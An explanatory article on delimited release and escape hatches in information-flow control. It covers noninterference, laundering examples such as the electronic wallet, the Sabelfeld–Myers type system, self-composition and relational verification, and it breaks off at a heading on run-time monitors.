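# Delimited release and escape hatches: specifying what information a program may declassify

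## Why do secure programs have to leak something, and how is a permitted leak described?

Information-flow control is the part of computer security that deals with where data goes after a program starts computing with it. Access control and encryption control who can read a file, but Kozyri, Chong and Myers (2022) point out in *Expressing Information Flow Properties* that neither directly restricts the values a program derives from it. For example, a payroll program has to read every salary, so its security depends on how much a stranger who sees its output can work out about any one of them.

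Most useful programs reveal something about their secrets on purpose. A login page shows whether a password guess was right, and a statistics office publishes averages. In 2003, Sabelfeld and Myers proposed delimited release in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, as a way to state what such a program may reveal and prove that it reveals nothing more. Peng Li and Steve Zdancewic followed in 2005 with relaxed noninterference. Both definitions loosen noninterference, an older requirement that forbids every leak.

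### High data, low data and two runs

Here, a program's memory is a table that gives each variable a value. Each variable also has a security level. High variables hold secrets, and low variables hold data that the attacker can see. Real systems may have many levels, but two are enough to show the idea. The attacker also knows the program's text, so they can learn more only from its output.

Noninterference is the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what the attacker can observe. Kozyri and colleagues credit it to a 1982 paper by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer. With two levels, Sabelfeld and Myers's version for a program $c$ comes to this:

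$$\forall M_1, M_2.\quad M_1 =_{low} M_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; \langle M_1, c\rangle \approx_{low} \langle M_2, c\rangle$$

Two starting memories, $M_1$ and $M_2$, may hold any values in their high variables but have the same values in all their low variables. If the program finishes when run from each, the low variables must also agree at the end.

The condition "if both runs finish" lets some leaks through. A program that returns 1 when the secret is even and loops forever when it is odd satisfies the formula, because an even run and an odd run never both finish. Someone who sees the program hang could still guess that the secret is odd. In *Reconciling Shannon and Scott with a Lattice of Computable Information*, Hunt, Sands and Stucki (2022) use a program like this to motivate a finer theory, though they too ignore running time.

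Most security rules can be checked against a single run of a program. If a program opens a forbidden file, the log of that run is enough to show the violation. Detecting a leak requires comparing two runs, which Kozyri and colleagues illustrate with a social network. Alice joins a group called "Broccoli Fans" and her boss starts seeing advertisements for broccoli. This alone does not show a leak, since the boss might have seen the same advertisements anyway. The evidence comes from a second possible run, in which Alice does not join the group and the advertisements do not appear.

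The comparison also catches leaks in which no data seems to move. Cohen (1977), in *Information Transmission in Computational Systems*, considered the statement `if a then b := x`. When `a` is false, `b` stays the same. An observer who sees this and knows that `x` differs from the old value of `b` learns that `a` was false. Earlier researchers had special names for such cases, but Cohen didn't need them because he tested whether two starting states that differ only in `a` can end with different values of `b`. He called this relation "strong dependency".

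### Three useful programs that fail

Sabelfeld and Myers list several harmless-looking programs that violate noninterference. The simplest publishes the parity of a secret number, that is, whether the number is odd or even. With `h` high and `l` low, the program is `l := parity(h)`, and one pair of runs is enough to sink it:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| `h` (high) at the start | 6 | 7 |
| `l` (low) at the start | 0 | 0 |
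| `l` (low) at the end | 0 | 1 |

The low values agree at the start and differ at the end, so the secret has affected what the attacker sees.

The same is true of a password checker. Suppose the stored password is "heron" in one memory and "otter" in the other, and the visitor types "heron" in both. The first run ends in a login and the second in a refusal. Even the refusal leaks information, since the visitor learns one word that is not the password. For the average salary, take two payrolls of three people that are identical except that one person earns 3,000 in the first and 3,300 in the second. The published averages differ by 100.

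Rewriting the program cannot avoid this problem. A login page whose answer does not depend on the stored password satisfies noninterference, but it either admits everybody or locks everybody out. Noninterference is also too coarse for choosing between programs that leak, because a password checker and a program that prints the password on the screen both violate it.

### Declassification, and how attackers abuse it

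Declassification, which Li and Zdancewic call downgrading, is the deliberate release of information derived from secrets. In Sabelfeld and Myers's small programming language, the programmer marks the release in the code, as in `l := declassify(parity(h), low)`. The mark changes only the security level of the result, not what the program computes, so a checker that would otherwise reject a high value in a low variable accepts this one.

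By itself, such a mark guarantees very little. Sabelfeld and Myers complain that earlier languages with declassification often gave little or no guarantee about what information was released. This allows laundering, the use of a permitted release to reveal more than the policy was meant to allow. For example, a programmer might apply a declassification meant for encrypted text to the plain text. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, describe a subtler case, in which a shop's policy allows at most four digits of a credit card number to appear in the log of a purchase. An attacker who can choose which digits are logged can pick four new ones for each purchase and learn all sixteen after four purchases.

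The shop's policy limits what a purchase may reveal but doesn't specify who picks the digits. Sabelfeld and Sands classify declassification policies along four dimensions: what information the program releases, who controls the release, where in the system it happens, and when (for instance, only after payment). The classification is still in use, for example in *Agent libOS* (2026), which describes a runtime for language-model agents. Delimited release and relaxed noninterference are what-policies. Menz, Hirsch and colleagues note in *Compositional security definitions for higher-order where declassification* (2026) that a what-policy cannot express where or when a release may take place, because it concerns only the relation between a program's inputs and its outputs.

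### Knowledge as a partition of the secrets

To say that a program may reveal "only the parity" of a number, one needs a precise account of what it is to know part of a secret. Sabelfeld and Sands describe the attacker's knowledge by the values that the attacker cannot tell apart. Put all possible secrets into classes, so that two values share a class when they look the same from outside. The result is a partition of the secrets. For a secret integer, three partitions mark out the range:

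| Partition | Classes | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| All | one class with every integer in it | nothing |
| Parity | the odd integers; the even integers | whether the secret is odd or even |
| Id (identity) | a separate class for each integer | the exact secret |

A finer partition means more knowledge. Mathematically each partition is an equivalence relation, and the middle row is the relation

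$$m \;\mathit{Parity}\; n \iff m \bmod 2 = n \bmod 2$$

which holds between two integers when they leave the same remainder on division by 2. Suppose the secret is 7 and the program publishes its parity. The attacker can now rule out every even number, and is left with the class of odd numbers, in which 7 looks no different from 3 or 1,001. Hunt and colleagues call this remaining class the observer's knowledge set, and concede that "uncertainty" might be the better word, since a smaller set means a sharper deduction.

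The partition does not depend on how a program encodes its answer. One of Hunt and colleagues' examples returns 1 for an even number and 0 for an odd one, and another returns the words "Even" and "Odd". Both split the integers into evens and odds, so both release the same information.

Two partitions can have the same number of classes and still reveal different information. Parity splits the integers into two classes, and so does whether a number is negative, but knowing one doesn't tell an attacker the other. Claude Shannon, whose 1948 theory measures quantities of information, made the same point in a little-read 1953 paper, observing that two sources with equal entropy need not produce the same information. Hunt and colleagues trace the partition model back to that paper. The model also covers attackers who combine answers. Someone who learns both the parity and the sign can place the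 secret in one of four classes (odd and negative, even and negative, and so on), which is a finer partition than either alone.

### Nothing beyond the permitted part

With partitions in hand, the general form of a what-policy is short. Assume that the attacker already knows the permitted part of the secret, then show that a run of the program teaches nothing more. For parity, Sabelfeld and Sands write the condition in this way, where $s(m)$ is what the attacker sees when the secret is $m$ and the public inputs stay fixed:

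$$\forall m, n.\quad m \;\mathit{Parity}\; n \;\Longrightarrow\; s(m) = s(n)$$

Any two secrets of the same parity must produce the same visible result. This is the same kind of requirement as noninterference, but it applies to fewer pairs of runs. For example, secrets 6 and 8 must produce the same result, but 6 and 7 may produce different ones because the policy allows the program to reveal parity.

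The parity program passes because it publishes 0 for every even secret and 1 for every odd one. The program `l := h mod 4`, which publishes the remainder on division by 4, fails because it publishes 2 for the secret 6 and 0 for the secret 8, although both are even. A program that always publishes 0 also passes, because the policy limits what a program may release but doesn't require it to release anything.

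Changing the partition changes the limit on what a program may leak. With All in place of Parity, every pair of secrets must look alike, and the condition is noninterference again. With Id, each secret is compared only with itself, so any program whose output depends only on its inputs passes. Every other what-policy for the secret lies between these two. Refining the partition can only remove pairs from the comparison, so a program that is secure under one policy stays secure when the policy permits more.

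*Epistemic Temporal Logic for Information Flow Security* (Balliu, Dam and Le Guernic, 2011) defines a program as secure for a permitted property of the starting values if any two runs that begin with the same low values and agree on that property produce the same outputs. One of the paper's examples outputs 1 if a secret `h` is zero and 2 otherwise. This program is secure if the permitted property is whether `h` is zero, but not if it is whether `h` is at least zero, because 0 and 1 are both at least zero but produce different outputs. A limit of one bit would not distinguish these two policies, since each permits the release of one yes-or-no answer.

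Balliu and colleagues attribute the idea to selective dependency, which Ellis Cohen published in 1978. His 1977 paper already contains the ingredients. In it, Cohen noticed that restricting the starting values can stop a leak. For example, if a program sets `b` to the whole number of times that 20 goes into `a`, then `b` ordinarily reveals information about `a`, but if `a` can only lie between 0 and 7, `b` is always 0 and reveals nothing.

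Cohen also warned against a misuse of such restrictions. In the program `if a then b := 0 else b := 1`, `b` never varies among the runs where `a` is true, or among those where `a` is false. Someone who checked the two cases separately might conclude that nothing leaks, even though `b` reveals `a` completely. Cohen therefore barred splits that depend on the secret itself. Such a split is invalid as a proof of secrecy but well suited to describing a permitted leak, because checking each class separately amounts to allowing the attacker to know the class in advance. Sabelfeld and Sands, in *A Per Model of Secure Information Flow in Sequential Programs*, later recast this idea in terms of equivalence relations (strictly, partial ones, which may leave some values out) and showed that their model covers Cohen's.

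A policy can specify a partition by naming a function. Listing the classes one by one would be impossible for all the integers or all possible payrolls. Two secrets are in the same class when the function gives the same result for both, a relation called the function's kernel. For example, the kernel of `parity` has two classes, the odd numbers and the even numbers. Delimited release specifies the partition with expressions from the program's text, while relaxed noninterference uses functions that the policy's author writes separately.

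## What does delimited release require of a program?

Delimited release takes its policy from the program's text. When a programmer writes `declassify(e, ℓ)`, the expression `e` becomes an escape hatch, which means the program may reveal the value of `e` on its initial data to anyone at security level `ℓ`. Sabelfeld and Myers allow any expression in the language as a hatch, unless it contains another `declassify`. They add that a programmer could also declare the hatches in a separate interface without changing the definition.

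Suppose a program $c$ contains exactly $n$ such expressions, with hatches $e_1, \ldots, e_n$ and levels $\ell_1, \ldots, \ell_n$. The program is secure if, for every level $\ell$,

$$\forall M_1, M_2.\quad \bigl(M_1 =_{\ell} M_2 \;\wedge\; \forall i \in \{i \mid \ell_i \sqsubseteq \ell\}.\; \langle M_1, e_i\rangle \approx \langle M_2, e_i\rangle\bigr) \;\Longrightarrow\; \langle M_1, c\rangle \approx_{\ell} \langle M_2, c\rangle$$

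The condition $M_1 =_{\ell} M_2$ limits the comparison to starting memories that look the same to an observer at level $\ell$. The next condition requires each hatch whose result this observer may see to have the same value in both memories. These are the hatches with $\ell_i \sqsubseteq \ell$, where $\sqsubseteq$ orders levels by confidentiality. If both conditions hold and both runs finish, the observer must see the same final values. If any of these hatches has different values in the two memories, the definition places no requirement on that pair of runs.

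When all data is either high or low, delimited release requires that if two starting memories agree on the low variables and on every escape hatch, the final low variables must agree too. Askarov and Sabelfeld restate the definition in roughly this way in *Localized Delimited Release*.

The level named in a `declassify` expression matters when there are more than two security levels. For example, a company might have public, staff and management data, with salaries at the management level. If a program contains `declassify(average, staff)`, it may show the average salary in a staff memo. But the escape hatch doesn't apply to public observers, so a program that copies the average to the company's public website violates delimited release.

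Like the parity condition earlier, the hatch condition in effect assumes that the attacker may already know what the program is permitted to release. *VERONICA* (2020) interprets it this way for concurrent programs. Askarov and Sabelfeld draw the awkward consequence that, if the policy treats the secrets as already partly released before the program runs, a program that runs from start to finish does not, strictly speaking, declassify anything during the run.

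Sabelfeld and Myers state that any program that satisfies noninterference also satisfies delimited release, and that the two requirements coincide for a program without declassify expressions. As Sabelfeld and Sands note, adding declassifications can never make a secure program insecure, so a programmer can make any leak satisfy the definition by adding enough escape hatches. For example, `l := h` fails, but `l := declassify(h, low)` passes. The definition tests whether a program follows its policy, but it can't be used to decide whether the policy is a good one.

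### Why the starting value matters

Both memories in the formula are starting memories. A hatch therefore stands for the value that its expression has before the program runs, whatever happens to its variables later. This is what blocks laundering. The smallest example comes from Askarov and Sabelfeld:

```
h1 := h2;
l := declassify(h1, low)
```

The programmer has declared `h1` releasable, but the program overwrites it with another secret, `h2`, before releasing it. Suppose two initial memories both have `h1` = 0, but `h2` is 1 in one and 2 in the other. Because the escape hatch `h1` has the same initial value in both, delimited release requires the final public values to agree. They are 1 and 2, so the program violates delimited release.

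If the definition instead compared the hatch's values at the moment of release, `h1` would by then be 1 in one run and 2 in the other, so the pair would be excluded from the comparison and the definition would accept the leaking program. Lux and Mantel show in *Declassification with Explicit Reference Points* that delimited non-disclosure, a rival definition that uses the value at the moment of release, has this problem. It accepts a program that copies one salary over ninety-nine others and then publishes the average, which now equals that salary.

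Because hatches refer to starting values, delimited release can also reject programs that look harmless. Lux and Mantel consider a program that reads 100 salaries from an input channel and then publishes their average. Delimited release, extended in the obvious way to cover input, rejects this program because the hatch refers to the values the salary variables held before the reading began, and two runs can agree on those values while reading different salaries. Lux and Mantel therefore let the policy name the point in the program at which each hatch takes its value. For the salary program, that point is just after the last input. A point placed too late would allow laundering again.

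### The electronic wallet

Sabelfeld and Myers also apply the definition to an electronic wallet. The secret `h` is the amount of money in the wallet, `k` is the public price of an item, and `l` is the public total the customer has spent in the current session.

```
if declassify(h >= k, low)
  then (l := l + k; h := h - k)
  else skip
```

The only hatch is `h >= k`, which is true when the customer can afford the item. Suppose the price is 4. Customers with 5 and 6 in their wallets can both pay, so the hatch has the same value for both and the public results must match. They do, because `l` rises by 4 either way and the remaining balances of 1 and 2 stay in a high variable. If a customer has only 3, `l` stays the same. The definition allows this public difference because the hatch's value differs too. A single purchase therefore reveals only whether `h >= k`.

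An attacker who writes the surrounding code can use the same test to read the whole balance. Let `h` be a number of `n` binary digits, where `n` is public. Apart from small changes to the stopping condition and the order of the steps, this is Sabelfeld and Myers's attack:

```
l := 0;
while n > 0 do
  k := 2^(n-1);
  if declassify(h >= k, low)
    then (l := l + k; h := h - k)
    else skip;
  n := n - 1
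```

The loop tries prices that are powers of two, starting with the largest, and buys whenever it can. With `h` = 5 and `n` = 3 it runs as follows:

| `k` | `h` before | `h >= k`? | `h` after | `l` after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 | yes | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | no | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0 | 5 |

When the loop ends, `l` is 5, the original balance. Each pass recovers one binary digit (5 is 101 in binary), so a 32-bit balance takes 32 passes. The loop also empties the wallet. Sabelfeld and Myers set this aside as a problem of data integrity rather than secrecy.

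Every release in this loop goes through the declared expression, so a check that only required secrets to leave through a declassify would accept it. One pair of initial memories shows that the loop violates delimited release. Let `h` be 5 in one and 6 in the other, with `n` = 3, `k` = 4 and `l` = 0 in both. Since 5 and 6 are both at least 4, the hatch has the same value in both memories, but `l` ends at 5 in the first run and at 6 in the second.

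The initial `k` matters even though the loop overwrites it immediately. If `k` started at 6, the hatch would be false for 5 and true for 6, so this pair would not show a violation. The program still violates delimited release, because the definition covers all pairs of memories and a single violation is enough.

By the same reasoning, delimited release rejects some programs written in good faith. Suppose the purchase runs twice in a row, with a price of 4 and balances of 5 and 8. Both customers can afford the first item, so the hatch has the same value for both at the start. Only the second customer can afford another, and the public totals end at 4 and 8. The totals reveal whether the customer had enough for two items, but the declared hatch only allows the program to reveal whether the customer had enough for one. A programmer who wants to allow this has to declare `h >= 2*k` as well, and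 write the test in that form before any money moves.

### Overwriting a secret with its parity

A program can also launder by way of a misleading label. Here is an example from Sabelfeld and Myers, slightly shortened:

```
h := parity(h);
if declassify(h = 1, low)
  then l := 1
  else l := 0
```

Anyone reading the hatch would expect the program to reveal whether the secret is 1. But when the test runs, `h` holds the parity of the original secret, so `l` ends up holding that parity. The secrets 2 and 3 show the violation. Neither is 1, so the hatch is false for both, but `l` ends at 0 for 2 and at 1 for 3.

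The repair is to drop the first line and declassify the parity directly:

```
if declassify(parity(h), low)
  then l := 1
  else l := 0
```

This version passes. The two programs give `l` the same final value from every starting memory, so they leak the same information. Only the second passes because the text of the hatch is the policy, and only the second program's text specifies what is released. Sabelfeld and Myers see this as an advantage because it forces the programmer to be explicit. They would also like to automate such rewrites, and they propose an ordering of programs to guide them. Program A is at least as secure as program B if any two memories that look alike after B runs also look alike after A runs.

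Overwriting a secret is not always a violation. The program `h := parity(h); l := declassify(h, low)` satisfies the definition, because its hatch is `h` itself. The policy permits the release of the entire initial secret, and the program reveals only the parity. (Sabelfeld and Myers's type system nevertheless rejects it, for changing `h` before the release.)

### A hatch fixes only a partition

The policy is written as text, but the definition depends only on how each hatch partitions the possible memories. Sabelfeld and Sands conclude that two hatches that produce the same partition express the same policy, even if they are written differently.

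In particular, `e` and `f(e)` are the same policy whenever `f` is one-to-one, meaning that it never gives the same result for two different inputs. For example, take the hatch `3*h + 7`. Two secrets give the same value only if they are equal, so every secret has a class to itself, just as it would with the hatch `h`. The definition therefore accepts

```
l := declassify(f(h), low);
l := h
```

for any one-to-one `f`. With `3*h + 7` this is reasonable, since anyone can subtract 7 and divide by 3. It is less comfortable when `f` is an encryption function, which is also one-to-one for a fixed key but which nobody without the key should be able to undo. The definition takes no account of the effort needed to work backwards, and released password hashes raise a similar problem.

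A reader of the policy also has to consider all the hatches together. Suppose one hatch is `parity(h)` and another is `h div 2`, which halves `h` and rounds down. Neither alone fully reveals a non-negative secret, since the first gives the same result for 4 and 6, and the second gives the same result for 4 and 5. But two memories that agree on both hatches must agree on `h`, so a program containing both may release all of `h`.

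### Hatches that depend on public data

A programmer can make a release conditional by using both secret and public variables in a hatch. Sabelfeld and Sands use `declassify(h * l)` for the policy that the program may release `h` only if the public variable `l` is not zero at the start. If `l` is 2, anyone can recover `h` by halving the value of the hatch. If `l` is 0, the hatch is 0 for every value of `h`, so the program's public output must not depend on `h`.

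The wallet works the same way, since the price `k` determines which balances the attacker may tell apart. Such a hatch partitions the secrets separately for each setting of the public variables. Cohen's original method partitioned the secrets alone, and Sabelfeld and Myers note that it could not represent the wallet's policy.

Sabelfeld and Sands also describe a hatch for selling information:

```
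if (payment > threshold) then topsecret else secret
```

A customer whose public payment exceeds the threshold may learn the more sensitive item, and anyone else may learn only the less sensitive one. As with any escape hatch, only the starting value of `payment` counts, so a program can't make a release permissible by changing the public variable. For example, if `x` is another low variable, the program `l := 1; x := declassify(h * l, low)` violates delimited release, because two memories that start with `l` = 0 and different values of `h` both give `h * l` the value 0 but end with different values of `x`.

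This protects against a program that fakes a payment, but it also rules out a legitimate program that receives the payment while running and then releases the goods. Staged release is difficult for a related reason. Rajani, Coleman and Kanabar build on delimited release in *A graded modal approach to relaxed semantic declassification*, but they believe it can't directly express a policy whose result is protected by a further policy, to be declassified later.

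### Either secret, but not both

Sabelfeld and Myers point out a policy that their definition cannot express. Consider a program that reveals one of two secrets:

```
if l then l := declassify(h1, low)
     else l := declassify(h2, low)
```

The program passes, as it should. But its hatches are `h1` and `h2`, and the definition treats every hatch as released, so a program with the same two hatches that published both secrets would also pass.

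If a public variable determines which of two secrets a program may release, a single conditional hatch can express the policy. Under the hatch `if l then h1 else h2`, a program that publishes both secrets fails. A policy that lets the program choose which secret to reveal, but never allows both, is harder to express. Ahmadian, Soloviev and Balliu (2023) observe in *Disjunctive Policies for Database-Backed Programs* that no single partition can express such a policy in general.

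For example, two secret bits form four possible pairs: 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the policy permits a program that publishes the first bit, no class can contain two pairs with different first bits. If it also permits a program that publishes the second bit, the same holds for second bits, so each pair is in its own class and the policy permits publishing both bits.

Hunt and Sands (2021), in *A Quantale of Information*, avoid this by allowing a policy to consist of several partitions. A program complies if its own partition, or a finer one, can be assembled from classes of the permitted partitions. Their example sets a public `w` to `(1, y)` if `x` is true and to `(2, z)` otherwise. Across all runs, `w` depends on both `y` and `z`, but in any single run an observer learns about either `x` and `y` or `x` and `z`. Each class therefore comes from either the partition for `x` and `y` or the one for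 `x` and `z`.

The condition is stricter than a limit of one bit. Xu, Tao and Tan (2026), in *Renaming or Tightness*, consider two secret bits and find that a program may not publish whether they are equal. The answer is a single yes or no, but it divides the possible secrets into the classes {00, 11} and {01, 10}, which belong to neither permitted partition.

A medical database might let a researcher learn any two of a patient's height, age and weight, but not all three, because the combination could identify the patient. Ahmadian and colleagues built the first checker for such policies, which works on programs that query databases.

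Checking them is harder than checking ordinary hatches, partly because a program may use the same secret twice. Xu and colleagues consider a summary `s` that reveals something about one of two clients, and a report that copies it with `u := s; w := s`. Together, the copies reveal no more than `s`. But a checker that labels each variable separately has to assume that `u` might reveal something about one client and `w` about the other, so it rejects the report. They prove that this problem affects every checker of a common and convenient design, which analyses a program once and then adapts the result to any policy by relabelling the variables. A checker can avoid this imprecision by applying the policy to the completed analysis instead of to each variable's label.

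### Runs that never finish

Like the version of noninterference it builds on, delimited release ignores runs that never finish, so a program can still leak secret information by hanging, even without an escape hatch. If the program produces no output until it ends, it can leak at most one bit per run this way, which is why many researchers tolerate the leak.

Askarov, Hunt and colleagues show in *Termination-Insensitive Noninterference Leaks More Than Just a Bit* that the argument fails for programs that produce output as they run. They describe a program that prints 0, 1, 2 and so on, and enters an endless loop as soon as the number printed equals the secret, so the last number on the screen is the secret. Three established checking tools, Jif, FlowCaml and the SPARK Examiner, accept such programs. Sabelfeld and Myers's language has no output command, so the problem doesn't affect their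 definition as it stands, but anyone who extends it to output has to decide how to treat runs that don't finish.

Askarov and colleagues also adapt noninterference to programs with output, still ignoring what an attacker learns from a program that hangs. They prove that no program satisfying their version can reliably reveal its secret much faster than by counting through the possible values. Counting would take far too long for a random 128-bit key, but only a moment for a four-digit PIN, which has just 10,000 possible values.

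## How can a program be checked against its escape hatches?

Delimited release is a condition on every pair of starting memories. A single 32-bit secret has about four billion values, so checking every pair is impractical. There is also no algorithm that can decide for every program whether the condition holds. If `l := h` comes after a long computation, the program leaks `h` only if the computation finishes, and no algorithm can predict that in general. A checker that never accepts a leaking program must therefore reject some secure ones or rely on a person to help with the proof.

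### The type system

Sabelfeld and Myers supply a type system along with their definition to check programs. A type system is a set of rules that a compiler applies to a program's text before the program runs. They say the textual form of their policies makes this check possible, since they knew of no automatic way to enforce Cohen's partitions.

The rules do two jobs. The first is to keep secrets out of low variables unless they pass through a `declassify`. Each variable has a fixed level, written $\Gamma(v)$, and an expression is as secret as its most secret part. The exception is `declassify(e, low)`, which counts as low whatever `e` contains. A program may not assign a high expression to a low variable, which rules out `l := h`. It doesn't yet rule out this program:

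```
if h then l := 1 else l := 0
```

Both assigned values are constants, but `l` ends up revealing whether `h` is true. The checker therefore also keeps track of a level called the program counter, or $pc$, which records how secret the conditions are that led to the current line. Inside a branch on `h`, $pc$ is high. An assignment of an expression with level $\ell$ to a variable $v$ has to satisfy

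$$\ell \sqcup pc \sqsubseteq \Gamma(v)$$

where $\sqcup$ gives the higher of two levels. When $pc$ is high, no assignment to `l` can pass. This part is much older than delimited release. Denning proposed such a check in 1977, and Volpano, Smith and Irvine proved it sound in 1996, according to Sabelfeld's lecture slides *From dynamic to static and back* (2009).

The second job is to make sure that a hatch still has its starting value when the program releases it. For this, the checker computes two sets for every piece of the program:

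- $U$ contains the variables that the piece updates.
- $D$ contains the variables that appear under a `declassify` in the piece.

For `l := declassify(h >= k, low)`, $U$ is {`l`} and $D$ is {`h`, `k`}. When one command follows another, the checker applies this rule:

$$\frac{\Gamma, pc \vdash c_1 : U_1, D_1 \qquad \Gamma, pc \vdash c_2 : U_2, D_2 \qquad U_1 \cap D_2 = \varnothing}{\Gamma, pc \vdash c_1;\, c_2 : U_1 \cup U_2,\; D_1 \cup D_2}$$

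If everything above the line holds, the conclusion below it also holds. The third condition, which is new, is that the first command may not update any variable that the second command uses in a declassification. A program may still release `h` and then overwrite it.

The rule for loops forbids the body to update any variable that the body or the loop's condition declassifies, because an update in one pass would come before the declassification in the next. An `if` needs no such restriction, because the program evaluates the condition first and then runs only one branch.

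The electronic wallet from the previous section passes:

| Piece of the program | $U$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|
| the condition `declassify(h >= k, low)` | none | `h`, `k` |
| `l := l + k` | `l` | none |
| `h := h - k` | `h` | none |
| the whole `if` | `l`, `h` | `h`, `k` |

The condition counts as low, so $pc$ stays low inside the branches and the program may update `l`. `h` is in both sets for the whole `if`, but the program updates it only after the test.

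Now put the purchase in a loop that buys up to `n` items:

```
while n > 0 do
  if declassify(h >= k, low)
    then (l := l + k; h := h - k)
    else skip;
  n := n - 1
```

The loop body updates `l`, `h` and `n`, and it declassifies an expression over `h` and `k`. The checker rejects the loop because `h` is both updated and used in the declassified expression. It does so correctly, for the same reason that delimited release rejects two purchases in a row.

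The attack that read the whole balance fails even earlier, because each pass sets the price `k`, which is in $D$, just before the test. The rule has to cover public variables like `k` because a program that could change the price could test the same balance against many prices, for example by raising `k` by 1 until the test failed.

### Why an accepted program is secure

Sabelfeld and Myers prove that every program the type system accepts satisfies delimited release. In the proof, they take two starting memories that agree on the low variables and the hatches, and follow both runs through the program piece by piece.

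When the program assigns to a low variable, every part of the assigned expression is either low, and therefore equal in the two memories, or inside a `declassify`, whose value is assumed to be the same in both. So both runs store the same value.

The proof needs $U$ and $D$ to handle a sequence $c_1; c_2$. Suppose the two runs have finished $c_1$ and still agree on the low variables. Repeating the argument for $c_2$ requires the hatches in $c_2$ to agree in these intermediate memories too, but the assumption covers only the starting ones. The condition $U_1 \cap D_2 = \varnothing$ ensures that $c_1$ has not changed any variable in those hatches, so they have the same values as at the start and the two runs still agree on them.

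For an `if` with a low condition, both runs take the same branch. If the condition is high, they may take different branches, but neither branch can change a low variable. A loop with a low condition makes the same number of passes in both runs, so the proof treats it as a sequence of copies of its body.

Askarov and Sabelfeld later reused these rules for localized delimited release, a stricter definition that also controls where a release happens. They only had to add a ban on declassifying inside a high branch.

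### Secure programs that the type system rejects

The proof works in one direction only. Sabelfeld and Myers's counterexample is the program that replaces a secret with its parity and then releases it:

```
h := parity(h);
l := declassify(h, low)
```

The first line puts `h` in $U$ and the second puts it in $D$, so the type system rejects the program even though it satisfies delimited release. The rule cannot distinguish an update that discards information from one that brings in another secret. It would reject the program even if the first line were `h := h`.

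The checker also rejects some programs because of their variables' security levels. After `l := declassify(h, low)`, it rejects `l := h`, although `l` already holds the value of `h`. It rejects `h := 0; l := h` because the level of `h` is fixed, so it still treats `h` as secret after 0 has replaced the secret value.

In return, the compiler reads the program only once, the programmer writes no proof, and the finished program runs at full speed. Many rejected programs are also easy to fix. For example, declassifying `parity(h)` directly satisfies the checker and gives readers a more accurate policy. The other methods are useful when such a rewrite is awkward or when the program is outside the small language the rules cover.

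### Self-composition

The type system never compares two runs. It imposes a discipline that guarantees how the comparison would turn out. Self-composition, which Barthe, D'Argenio and Rezk named in 2004, makes the comparison itself. It joins the program to a copy of itself with renamed variables, assumes that the low variables and the hatches match at the start, and asks whether the low variables match at the end. For the parity program, this gives:

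```
assume l = l' and h = h';
h  := parity(h);   l  := h;
h' := parity(h');  l' := h';
assert l = l'
```

An ordinary program verifier can now check this property, because it concerns single runs of a longer program instead of two runs of the original. In this example the assertion always holds, so the verifier accepts the program that the type system rejected.

The method also detects the leak in the parity program with the misleading hatch `h = 1`. Here the assumption is only that `h = 1` and `h' = 1` are both true or both false. Starting values of 2 for `h` and 3 for `h'` satisfy this assumption but make the assertion fail, so a verifier that searches for counterexamples can report a pair of memories that demonstrates the leak.

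In principle, the assertion holds for all starting values exactly when the program satisfies delimited release. The translation also preserves how delimited release treats endless runs, because such runs never reach the assertion.

The difficulty is in proving the assertion when there are loops. Suppose the policy declares the hatch `h * n`, where `n` is a public number that is never negative, and the program multiplies by repeated addition:

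```
l := 0;
while n > 0 do (l := l + h; n := n - 1)
```

The type system rejects this program because `h` flows into `l` without a `declassify`. Self-composition can show that the program is secure by showing that two runs compute the same thing, but only if a person or tool first works out what the loop computes and states it as an invariant, a condition that holds on every pass. Here, the invariant is that `l + h * n` equals the starting value of `h * n`.

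Terauchi and Aiken (2005), who extended self-composition to the policies of Li and Zdancewic, found this a serious obstacle for the verifiers of the time. They used security types to find where both copies must take the same path, and ran the copies in step there. In the multiplication example, the two loops make the same number of passes. If they advance together, the invariant can be that `l + h * n` is equal in the two copies, with no reference to the starting values.

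### Relational proofs

A programmer can also state the comparison as a theorem and prove it in a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. In *A Monadic Framework for Relational Verification* (2017), Grimm, Maillard and colleagues do this in F*, which is both a programming language and a proof assistant. F* can represent a program that changes memory as a mathematical function from a starting memory to a result and a final memory. A claim about two runs then becomes a claim about one function applied to two memories, and an automatic solver proves much of it.

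The two sides of the comparison don't need to look alike. Grimm and colleagues prove, for example, that two functions that sum the same range of numbers are equivalent, although one counts up and the other counts down. Many earlier logics compare programs by matching their structure line by line, which is of little use here. The proof instead uses a lemma that relates three runs: counting up over the whole range, counting up over the first part, and counting down over the rest.

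For information flow, Grimm and colleagues combine relational proofs in F* with type checking, using types for routine code and the solver for the difficult parts. They track declassification with extra state that exists only for the proof. The method requires code that always terminates, and a person must state the theorem and supply lemmas when the solver gets stuck. Grimm and colleagues judge the effort comparable to proving ordinary properties of single runs in F*. KeY, a verifier for Java, also supports relational proofs, with the permitted releases written into a method's contract.

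### Concurrent programs

The type system's fixed levels are a handicap when a program has several threads. In the main example in *VERONICA*, threads share a buffer that holds public or secret data depending on a mode variable, and one thread may release a secret item only if the item passes a signature check. A fixed high level would prevent threads from copying even public items from the buffer to a low variable, and a fixed low level would prevent them from putting secrets in the buffer.

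*VERONICA* assigns no level to the buffer and relies on annotations that describe what is true whenever the program reaches a given line. An annotation might record that the thread holds the buffer's lock and that the buffer contains public input. The user first proves that the annotations are correct, then uses them to prove each thread secure on its own. A theorem combines these proofs into a result for the whole program.

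Hatches in *VERONICA* are functions of the inputs read so far, such as the average of the last five. This avoids the problem that Lux and Mantel found with salaries that arrive after the program starts. *VERONICA* must then check that a released value is the permitted one, so it requires the released expression to equal the hatch in every state that the annotation allows. Comparing numbers is not enough, because if the average happens to be 42, the program could release an unrelated secret that is also 42.

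Checks for delimited release restrict how a program may branch on secrets. Suppose a policy permits the release of a person's day and month of birth, but not the year. A program outputs the day if the person was born after 2000 and the month otherwise. The policy permits the release of either value, but the choice between them reveals something about the year. *VERONICA*'s basic security condition can fail to detect this leak, so its theorem for delimited release covers only programs that never branch on a secret they may not release. The original type system is less restrictive. It allows such a branch as long as only high (secret) variables change inside it.

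The drawback is that the program must be annotated. *VERONICA* can infer some of the annotations, and it reports that checking correct ones takes little effort for people experienced with Isabelle, the proof assistant it uses. An outside verifier can do the checking instead and needs fewer annotations, but the user must then also trust that verifier.

### Run-time monitors

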